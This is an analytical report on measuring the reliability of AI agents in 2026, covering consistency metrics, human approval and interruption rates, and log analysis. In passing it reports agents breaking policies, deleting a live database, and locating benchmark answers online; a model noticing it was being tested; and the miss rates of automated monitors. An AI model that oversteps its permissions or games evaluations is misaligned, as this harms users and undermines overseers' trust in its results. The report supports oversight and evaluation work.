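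The Princeton group leaves this in because it wants to describe the runs it observed "rather than estimate a hypothetical population." That's reasonable for comparing agents with equal numbers of runs. An airline, however, also wants to know about customers who haven't written in yet, so it needs an estimate for the population. It can get one by comparing pairs of runs on the same task. Four successes and one failure make ten pairs, of which six agree and four disagree, so the estimate is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Averaged over many tasks, this estimate is correct for any number of runs, though it is noisy and can be negative on a single task. If GPT-5.5 had three runs per task on τ-bench, this method lowers its outcome consistency from 0.83 to 0.74. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) also treats consistency as something to estimate and test statistically, including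 when the same request is worded differently.

### Robustness

Each robustness measure is a ratio:

robustness = min(accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, 1).

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.9. So does one that falls from 40% to 36%.

Twelve of the 15 agents score 0.95 or more for handling faults, and most also do well when formats change. Scores for handling changes in wording vary more, from 0.76 to 0.96 on average and from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA. The group concludes that agents handle technical failures gracefully but remain sensitive to phrasing. A slightly misread request on τ-bench still leads to one of a few possible tool calls, but on GAIA it can lead to a different web search, and every later step depends on what the agent finds.

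The fault test is milder than "20% of calls" suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in only 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent gets an error on about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls in a run has a 19% chance of getting at least one error. Scores near 1 therefore mean that agents do well when errors are rare. The test doesn't measure what would happen if the airline's booking system failed for an hour.

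The rewordings also have flaws. One GAIA-style example in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions that the tower is in France and asks about Paris, which does the first two steps for the agent. GPT-4o had instructions to keep all the information, but the paper describes only filters that remove formatting and very short texts. If a rewording left out a detail the agent needed, the failure would count against the agent.

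The cap at 1 also means chance can lower a score but never raise it above 1. Suppose an agent normally gets 80% and rewording doesn't affect it. If it happens to get 82% on the reworded tasks, it scores 1, but at 78% it scores 0.975.

### Predictability

An agent that sometimes fails can still be useful if its stated confidence shows the operator which results to check. Suppose two agents each succeed on seven of ten tasks. Agent A states 70% confidence every time, while Agent B states 95% on its seven successes and 30% on its three failures.

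Calibration compares confidence with results. It sorts the runs into ten bands by stated confidence and takes

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in band b − average confidence in band b|,

where n_b is the number of runs in band b and N is the total. Agent A is perfectly calibrated, because it says 70% and succeeds 70% of the time. Agent B's statements are off by 5 points on its successes and by 30 points on its failures, so it scores 1 − (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30) = 0.875.

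Discrimination measures how often a success had higher confidence than a failure, across all pairs of one success and one failure. Ties count as half, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The group calculates the Brier score as 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.875 |
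| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The airline should prefer Agent B, because it could then send every result below 50% confidence to staff, who would catch all three failures. Agent A's confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help the airline choose which results to check.

In the Princeton tests, calibration has improved in newer models, with a best score of 0.97 on GAIA, but discrimination has not improved with it. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest accuracy, 79.2%, but a discrimination of only 0.57, while an agent with 25.7% accuracy reaches 0.76. The paper describes all the agents as severely overconfident on τ-bench. For most of them, keeping only the most confident results improved accuracy no more than picking results at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

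Some of the improvement in calibration may come from higher accuracy. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench rose from 60.3% to 79.5% and the Brier score rose from 0.70 to 0.84. With the same gain in accuracy, an agent that claimed 95% confidence on every run would have gone from 0.64 to 0.81 without getting any better at telling which runs had failed. Discrimination also rose, from 0.57 to 0.72, which higher accuracy alone wouldn't cause. But GPT-5.5 failed only 16 of its 78 runs, and the 95% margin of error on the increase in discrimination is about ±0.18 even if all the runs are independent.

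A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, objects that self-reported confidence is unreliable and depends on how the question is phrased. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of commercial models have no practical alternative, because they can't see the model's internal states, training a separate predictor requires labelled examples, and a second model adds cost and delay. That defence is fair, since operators would rely on the same self-reports. A bigger problem for the refund agent is that agents in the tests report their confidence after the run, by which time a refund would already have been paid. An airline would have to ask before the payment, and the agent might be better or worse calibrated at that point.

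### Safety and the total score

Compliance is the share of runs in which the judge model finds no violation. On τ-bench, the rules forbid exposing other customers' data, cancelling bookings without being asked, refunding wrong amounts and skipping identity checks, among other things. For each run with a violation, the judge's rating of the worst one becomes a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity, so a high harm score means mild violations. The combined score is

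safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm).

One agent on the tracker has a compliance of 0.94 and a harm score of 0.47. Its safety score is 1 − 0.06 × 0.53, or about 0.97.

The overall reliability score leaves safety out:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3.

The consistency score is the average of the scores for outcomes, actions and resources, with the two action measures together counting for one third. Predictability is the Brier score alone, since it already reflects calibration and discrimination. Robustness is the average of its three measures. For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, the three dimensions are 0.839, 0.844 and 0.973, which average 0.89.

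The group keeps safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. It argues that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time shouldn't get a high safety score. Yet the group's own formula gives this agent 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Leaving safety out of the total keeps that 0.99 from raising the agent's reliability score, but the safety score still looks excellent. The paper's other advice, to treat safety as a hard constraint, is more useful. An airline could refuse to deploy any agent that refunded a wrong amount in testing, whatever its average score.

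The harm score also depends on very few runs. GPT-5.5's compliance of 0.936 means it broke rules in 5 of 78 runs, and GPT-5.2's 0.949 means it did so in 4. Their harm scores, 0.40 and 0.375, are averages over only those runs, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. The better-supported findings are that recent models break fewer rules and that wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation.

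### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The paper's main claim is that over two years agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The group found moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

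The formulas account for some of this flatness. An agent with the same chance of success on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.36 at 20% accuracy, 0 at 50% and 0.36 again at 80%, so it could quadruple its accuracy and end with the same score. This is deliberate, because an agent that always fails is predictable, but the models in the study span about the same range. Their accuracy on GAIA runs from 12.9% to 79.2%, and the least accurate agent's outcome consistency of 0.84 matches the highest of any agent. It would be more informative to compare how often the old and new models fail, using only tasks that both usually solve.

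Scores for faults and changed formats also make up two ninths of the total, and many agents already have nearly full marks on both, so even a large improvement in either would barely change the total. The group accepts that its tests cover only some of the disruptions agents meet in use. It recommends benchmarks that can generate new disruptions, such as renamed fields and new versions of a tool's interface.

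It's also unclear what would count as slow. In the blog post, the group notes that a straight line through its results would reach 100% reliability in about three years, but it doesn't believe this projection because it expects going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. But the total isn't a success rate, so 0.87 doesn't mean a 13% failure rate, and there is no obvious way to compare growth in the total with growth in accuracy.

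The individual measures are better evidence for the claim. Gemini 3.5 Flash answers four in five GAIA questions correctly, but its confidence hardly indicates which answers are right. GPT-5.5 has a robustness of 0.95 on GAIA but an outcome consistency of 0.60. An operator couldn't have inferred either weakness from the accuracy figures.

As of late November 2026, the tracker had no models newer than these, and the group has paused new entries on its wider ranking of agents, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Later evidence comes from other kinds of tests. The data company Toloka compared GPT-5.6 with its predecessor on business workflows and advises caution about upgrading. Toloka's *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that about two thirds of the tasks on which GPT-5.6 did worse involved a wrong value or unnecessary actions, such as creating a duplicate ticket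 or making further changes after the correct one. Eleven other upgrades within model families all improved results on the same tasks. Toloka can't rule out a hidden change in how the provider served the model. In Google's *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra was very consistent on easy questions without tools, but it isn't known whether that carries over to agents on GAIA.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

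The measures can separate agents with equal accuracy, as long as that accuracy is below 100%. For example, the steady and erratic agents that both average 80% would have outcome consistencies of 1 and 0.36. Critics could argue that developers should just raise accuracy, since the distinction between accuracy and reliability disappears at 100%. Rabanser and colleagues reply in an appendix that agents will probably stay below 100% for the foreseeable future because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

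The objection is stronger under the corrected formula than this reply suggests. The preprint's denominator was meant to remove the effect of the success rate, but the constant 0.25 in the corrected formula doesn't do that. If an agent has the same chance of success on every task, raising that chance from 80% to 95% raises its outcome consistency from 0.36 to 0.81. The Brier score also tends to rise with accuracy, as it did for GPT-5.5. So above 50%, higher accuracy raises reliability scores, even though the paper describes the measures as independent of raw accuracy.

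If an agent is accurate enough, the pattern of its failures stops mattering. The accuracy required depends on volume and stakes, and for unattended work with high stakes, the blog post suggests 99.9% to 99.999%. If the airline handles 10,000 refunds a month, 99% accuracy means 100 wrong ones, 99.9% means 10, and 99.999% means about one every ten months. Knowing that most mistakes involve vouchers helps a lot when there are 100 a month, but staff can deal with one every ten months when it happens.

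### When varied behaviour is useful

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is of little use, and an agent that knows several ways to find a fact can try another when a website is down. The paper allows users to weight, drop or reinterpret any dimension. It recommends leaving out the measures of actions when flexibility matters, and using them when an auditor has to follow how the agent reached its result.

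That choice makes little difference in these results. Dropping the measures of actions changes GPT-5.5's consistency on GAIA from 0.61 to about 0.60 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 0.75 to about 0.77. Dropping outcome consistency is harder to justify for tasks with one right answer. The refund agent may look things up in any order, but two customers with the same fare should get the same refund.

### Weights and missing dimensions

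The weights are equal by default, and the group tells users to look at the measures that matter for their own application. PREreview's reviewer wants more guidance. A bank, for example, would care far more about rule-breaking than about varying costs, but the paper doesn't explain how to turn such priorities into weights. The reviewer also asks whether some measures rise and fall together, in which case the total would count the same property twice.

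Changing the weights can change which agent ranks higher. On GAIA, the agent with 25.7% accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.82, above GPT-5.5's 0.79, because it is much more consistent (0.80 against 0.61). An airline that plans to send low-confidence cases to staff might give predictability 60% of the weight and the other two dimensions 20% each. GPT-5.5 would then lead by 0.79 to 0.78. Neither ranking is much use for choosing an agent, since the first agent gets about three quarters of the questions wrong. Overall reliability makes sense only alongside accuracy, and the group recommends reporting the two together.

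The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the four dimensions and adds recoverability and governability for systems that change things outside themselves or keep a memory. Recoverability would distinguish the Replit deletion, after which Jason Lemkin got the database back, from the same deletion with no way to restore the data. The review also warns that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and they list this small basis for general conclusions among their limitations.

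### A model grades safety

GPT-4o, released in 2024, judged whether much newer agents had broken a rule and how serious each violation was. PREreview's reviewer calls this a recursive problem, because a judge that misjudges harm makes the safety scores wrong. The group replies that only a model can read so many logs, and that the possible harms are too varied for fixed rules. It plans to add measures that people have validated and others that need no judge.

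Until then, small error rates in the judge could account for much of the result. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs, about four of GPT-5.5's five violations on τ-bench would be false alarms. If it instead missed half of the real violations, the true number would be twice as high. A person could read the five flagged logs in an afternoon and settle whether those violations were real. They would also need to check a sample of the other 73 logs to find any that GPT-4o missed.

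## February to August 2026: approvals, interruptions and overrides as evidence

People who supervise an agent judge its work many times a day, such as when a staff member approves or refuses a refund, or a programmer stops a coding agent that has started editing the wrong file. These judgments come from real work, and an operator can easily count them if the log records permissions and decisions. In 2026 Anthropic published large amounts of data on such decisions. Much of the data depends on people's habits and the product's settings as well as on the agent, so many approvals and few interruptions do not by themselves show that an agent is reliable.

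### Four rates and their denominators

An override is any human act that stops, rejects, corrects or reverses what the agent was doing. A turn is everything the agent does between a message from the user and its next stop. Four measures are common:

- approval rate = permission prompts approved / permission prompts shown
- interruption rate = turns that a person stopped midway / all turns
- rate of agent-initiated stops = turns that the agent ended to ask the person something / all turns
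- interventions per session = overrides / sessions

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives two further versions:

intervention rate = Σ h_i / N

interventions per step = Σ H_i / Σ T_i,

where N is the number of runs, h_i is 1 if a person stepped in during run i and 0 if not, H_i is the number of times they did, and T_i is the number of steps. Suppose nine runs take 20 steps each without an override, and a tenth takes 220 steps and needs 12 overrides. The intervention rate is 10%, there are 1.2 interventions per run, and there are 0.03 per step. All three figures are correct, but only the first shows that the trouble was confined to one run.

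The numerator varies too. *AI Agent Systems* counts a manual approval as an intervention, along with corrections and rollbacks. By that definition the airline's refund agent needs an intervention on every refund above $300, even if it never makes a mistake.

### Anthropic's study of February 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from the company's public API and from Claude Code. Thousands of customers run agents of many kinds through the API, but Anthropic can't reliably link their requests into sessions, so it analysed each tool call separately. It can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but nearly all of the work in them is programming.

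Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Viewed separately, the first trend could be read as growing trust and the second as a worsening agent.

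Other explanations are also plausible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. An agent that doesn't pause for approval may also work longer in each turn, which gives the user more time to interrupt it, so interruptions per minute of work would be a fairer comparison. The data cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised the agent differently from the start. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would separate a change in habits from a change in who is in the sample.

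Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The two figures are more convincing together, because a fall in interventions alone could mean people had stopped paying attention. However, Claude judged which tasks were hardest and whether they succeeded. The product and the staff's skill with it also changed over those months.

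Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping, using 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostics or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
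| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

At least 19% of the interruptions (the last three rows) had nothing to do with a fault, and the largest group includes both errors by the agent and facts that the user hadn't supplied. The 9% interruption rate therefore can't be read as a failure rate. Stops by the agent are just as mixed, since they include correct behaviour, such as asking for a missing password, as well as unnecessary questions. Claude's questions do increase with difficulty to some extent, as it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

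Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API. Claude classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% as having a person involved in some way, and 0.8% (about 8,000 calls) as apparently irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Irreversible calls are probably concentrated in agents whose job is to send messages or make payments, but if they were spread evenly, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

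Claude made these classifications because privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying data. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security tests.

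### What public coding logs add

Researchers outside the company can check some of this against logs that programmers have chosen to publish. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from public software projects. In the Claude Code sessions, people interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the agent stopped to ask a question in 3.0% to 3.2%. Anthropic had found more questions than interruptions. The populations differ, since the *SWE-chat* users are early adopters working in public. The counting methods may also differ. *SWE-chat* illustrates agent stops with Claude Code's dedicated question tool, and a question in ordinary text at the end of a turn might not be counted.

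Users let the agent finish and then objected on roughly 46% of prompts, about ten times as often as they interrupted it. A company that logged only interruptions would miss most of the objections.

The 46% figure depends on what counts as pushback. Baumann and colleagues count a message that supplies missing information as a correction. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, excludes information that the agent could not have had. A programmer's message that the test server moved yesterday could therefore count as pushback under the first definition but not the second. The second definition is closer to a measure of the agent's faults, although it still relies on a model to determine what information the agent could have had.

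### Permission prompts and plans

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most permission prompts with auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%.

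The approval rate could be this high because nearly all requests were fine or because people had stopped reading them. The rate also depends on which requests reach a person. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in manual mode requires approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

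Sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed-off part of the computer, also changes the approval rate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that approving sandboxed actions automatically cut the number of prompts by 84%. Suppose a user approves 970 of 1,000 prompts. If a sandbox removes 840 prompts that the user would have approved, the user approves 130 of the remaining 160. The approval rate falls from 97% to 81%, although neither the agent's behavior nor the user's judgment has changed.

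People who read an approval prompt may still lack the information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. In one such prompt, the agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but executes whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases of damage, they can't show how often approvals go wrong.

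For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so, which suggests that people who read code carefully don't necessarily read approval prompts carefully. Approving without close review was more common among people who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). The answers are self-reported, and the survey can't establish what caused the difference.

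People scrutinize plans more closely, probably because a plan sets out a whole approach in words before the agent changes anything. In the Stanford group's public logs, the tool call that presents a plan made up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. This fits the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

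A user may reject a good plan to add a detail, so a 39% rejection rate doesn't mean that 39% of plans were bad. The log should record the reason for each rejection. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools distinguish rejecting one action from ruling out an entire approach. For example, if a programmer declines a database command because the database shouldn't change at all, the agent has misunderstood the task, but declining it because a colleague is using the database is little evidence of a fault in the agent. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may approve out of fatigue.

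### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

Field data can't show how many of the approved 97% should have been approved. To find out whether people catch bad requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Each worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through the session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only the text of the prompt had been changed, so approving it did no damage.

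The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved and that people refused 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
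| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the check would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the check alone. If people's success had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught only 6, so people and the check seem to have missed some of the same commands. An operator that adds human approval after the check gets little extra protection.

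Fatigue appears to have made testers less likely to refuse dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's refusal rate stayed flat. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case the decline would partly reflect differences between testers.

The testers had less reason to be careful than programmers whose own files are at risk, and they were working in a test environment, where a dangerous command may seem harmless. So 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands in their own projects, but the result shows that a person can approve a long series of actions without really checking them.

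The study doesn't show how often the check blocks harmless actions, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had measured both kinds of error on an earlier version. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage, which reasons about the actions the first one flags, cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts wear people down but points out that the newer version still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites an outside benchmark that also found that automated permission systems miss some cases.

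### How much information an approval carries

A likelihood ratio shows how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate. For an approval, it is

P(approved | safe) / P(approved | dangerous).

The testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 86.4%. If people approve 97% of safe requests, a safe request is 1.12 times as likely to be approved as a dangerous one (0.97/0.864). If one request in 100 is dangerous, approval raises the odds that a request is safe from 99:1 to about 111:1, so the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 1% to 0.9%.

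This calculation is illustrative, because it combines a rate from live use with a rate from paid testers, and the 97% covers all prompts, including any dangerous ones. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the 97%. Even if people approved every safe request, the ratio would be 1/0.864, or 1.16. After 50 prompts, when testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands, it would be at most 1.05.

On the same figures, a dangerous request is about 4.5 times as likely to be rejected as a safe one (0.136/0.03), so a rejection raises the chance of danger from 1% to 4.4%. A rejection therefore carries much more information than an approval, but most rejected requests would still be safe. Rejections are useful for finding cases to investigate. Anthropic built its set of 52 dangerous actions partly from actions that its employees had denied.

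Approvals can be more informative than this in other settings. Yan had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day with 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the required ones and 40.3% of the overreaching ones, a ratio of 2.3. The prompts described each action in plain language, and 18 decisions may be too few to cause much fatigue.

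The design of the prompts also affected the approval rate. Participants who first set their own rules for types of action mostly chose to be asked each time, and they then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison isn't fully random, because they saw only the actions that their rules sent to them. An approval can also be a considered choice, so it shows that a person consented but not that the agent stayed within its task. Thirty of the 34 participants who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many people might welcome.

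An airline could measure the ratio for its own staff by occasionally adding a fake improper refund to the approval queue, with the payment disabled. If staff approve 98% of proper refunds and 2 of 20 fake ones, the ratio is 0.98/0.10, or 9.8, and an approval is useful evidence that a refund is proper. If they approve 18 of the 20, the ratio is 1.09 and an approval provides almost no evidence.

### Harm in flagged live sessions

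Anthropic also compared the check with manual approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

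Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them with serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 24. If they also flagged enough harmless sessions to bring the totals to 381 for manual approval and 1,000 for auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the systems flagged sessions for attempts that the check had blocked. Selection could also bias the comparison the other way and hide a larger advantage for auto mode. The announcement doesn't give the rate at which each mode's sessions were flagged, which would help settle this, or the number of sessions behind either percentage.

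The users also differed. Auto mode was optional at the time, and people who chose it may have had different tasks, skills or safeguards. Grading is also difficult because in a manual session the user may have clicked to approve the action that did the harm. The grader has to decide whether that click counts as asking for the action, and a small change in the grader's instructions could change the 6.3% figure.

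Anthropic was also studying its own product in an announcement that made it the default. The company has published unflattering results too, including the 17% miss rate, so the comparison shouldn't be dismissed, but a randomised trial would be more convincing. Such a trial would assign similar users to one mode or the other by chance and have someone outside the company grade a sample of all sessions.

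### Counting blocked actions instead

Once an automatic check replaces the prompts, the approval rate is no longer meaningful, and operators may count blocked actions instead. That count can include false alarms, so someone has to review a sample of the blocks to find out how many were justified. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a blocked action and calls this evidence that the check is useful. But if the earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action applied there, a session with 26 harmless actions would also have a 10% chance of at least one block.

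The check can also be inconsistent. Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a similar check, runs its test cases repeatedly to find those the check sometimes allows and sometimes blocks. Cursor says that only a small share of actions reach the check, because fixed rules or a sandbox cover the rest. Counts of blocks are therefore comparable over time only if the check, the rules and the sandbox stay the same.

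### Reversals, rejected plans and randomised comparisons

Reversals are among the most informative overrides, because somebody saw the result and undid it. The airline can count refunds that staff later cancelled as wrong, divided by all refunds the agent paid. For programming, Baumann and colleagues measure

code survival rate = agent-written lines that reach the commit / agent-written lines left when the agent finishes,

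where a commit is a saved version of the project. The rate was 65.4%, so people changed or removed about a third of what the agent left them. When the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, the code had not reappeared in any form in 92 of them.

Code survival has two weaknesses as a measure of reliability. Sessions in which the user abandons all of the agent's work never enter the data, which makes agents look better. Code can also survive because nobody read it. The survival rate was 69.9% in sessions where the agent wrote practically everything, compared with 62.6% where people wrote some of the code themselves. The difference may reflect better output or less scrutiny. A low reversal rate is good evidence of reliability only when someone was in a position to notice the mistakes. Finding the mistakes nobody noticed requires people to review finished sessions.

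Rejected plans are also informative because the user has usually considered the approach, and the rejection comes before the agent does any damage. An operator can track the share of plans that users reject because the agent misunderstood the task, separately from those rejected because the user changed their mind.

Approval rates, interruption rates and interventions per session are misleading on their own, because each can improve when people stop paying attention. Interventions per session are much more useful in a randomised test. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Meta, in which a second model monitored a coding agent and sent it corrections that users couldn't see. Meta split its live traffic evenly for 15 days. In the half with corrections, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session, and failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. The two groups had similar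 engineers and tasks, so differences in the engineers' habits are unlikely to explain the results.

Fewer interventions aren't always better. Nanda and colleagues found that some corrections led the agent to stop and consult the user before it went further off course. These consultations were justified, but they increased the number of interventions.

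## May 2026: reading the logs behind the scores

In a benchmark, a program checks the end of each run and records a pass or a fail, and nobody interrupts the agent or reverses a bad refund. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that these results can't support a decision to deploy an agent unless somebody also reads the logs. Some of them work for organisations that make log-reading tools and would benefit if the practice spread, but they argue mostly from published cases.

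### From a score to a decision

An airline that deploys a refund agent because of its τ-bench score assumes that the score reflects what the agent can do, that this ability will be useful with real customers, and that a capable agent is also safe to use.

A score can overstate or understate what an agent can do. Princeton University researchers found eight cases in which an agent had located the answers to AssistantBench, a test of web research, online. A pass-or-fail grader passes a correct answer whether the agent copied it or researched it. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a scoring bug that made METR underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on a set of software tasks.

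A capable agent may produce work that people can't use. In a METR study, software project maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, often because the code was hard to read or didn't follow the project's standards.

A successful result can also hide conduct that an operator would never allow. In *ST-WebAgentBench* (2025), another case that Kirgis and colleagues collected, web agents managed code repositories and online shops under a written policy. They broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

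### Inputs, execution and outputs

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into three parts. The inputs are everything the agent has before it starts, including the task, the policy, the tools and the scaffold's settings. The execution covers the model's messages and reasoning, its tool calls, their results and any errors. The outputs are the final submission, the reason the run stopped, and the grader's input, rules and decision.

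Inputs can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider each supply some of them. For example, AssistantBench's instructions are to return a blank answer if the agent can't find the information, but the scaffold the Princeton group used had instructions to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer. Someone who read only the execution, and not the conflicting instructions, would blame the agent for the error.

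How much data the airline has to keep depends on what it wants to find out. A record of the execution is enough to show whether the refund agent recovers when a tool times out. Deciding whether the agent broke a rule also requires the policy in force that day. Deciding whether a failed test run was the agent's fault requires the answer key and the grader's decision as well. OpenTelemetry leaves out message contents by default, which makes most of this work impossible.

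Logs should also include error messages. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test of harmful behaviour whose error messages showed a folder path containing the word "benchmark". The path revealed to the model that it was being tested, and researchers noticed this only later.

### Four principles

Kirgis and colleagues' first principle is to decide what the analysis is for, because that determines how much proof it needs. If the airline wants to find wrongly deleted bookings, a few confirmed cases are enough to act on. People can quickly dismiss false alarms, so the search should err towards flagging too much. If the airline wants to know how often the agent misreads the fare rules, it has to measure both false alarms and missed cases, because both distort the answer.

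Next, the analyst checks that the log contains everything needed to answer the question. For example, if the log omits the refund policy, a judge model can't determine whether a generous refund was allowed.

The third principle concerns labels. The analyst starts with a broad question, reads some logs and gradually turns the question into a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a behaviour is present. A judge model applies the rubric to the logs, and people label a sample from each of the judge's categories. The sample should consist of runs that nobody used to write the rubric, since a rubric tends to fit the examples that shaped it. Dubois and colleagues add that the people should not see the judge's labels first. Comparing the two sets of labels gives three measures:

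- sensitivity, or recall: the share of real cases that the judge flags
- specificity: the share of other runs that the judge leaves alone
- precision: the share of flagged runs that are real cases

Finally, the analyst relates the labels to the outcomes. If agents took shortcuts only in runs that failed anyway, the shortcuts didn't inflate the score. For a behaviour that may affect success, the simplest measure is

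risk ratio = P(success | behaviour present) / P(success | behaviour absent).

In the Princeton group's logs, agents that fixed a failed tool call or a missed instruction were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed as agents that didn't. The repairs may not have caused the success, because both may be more likely on easy tasks. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment.

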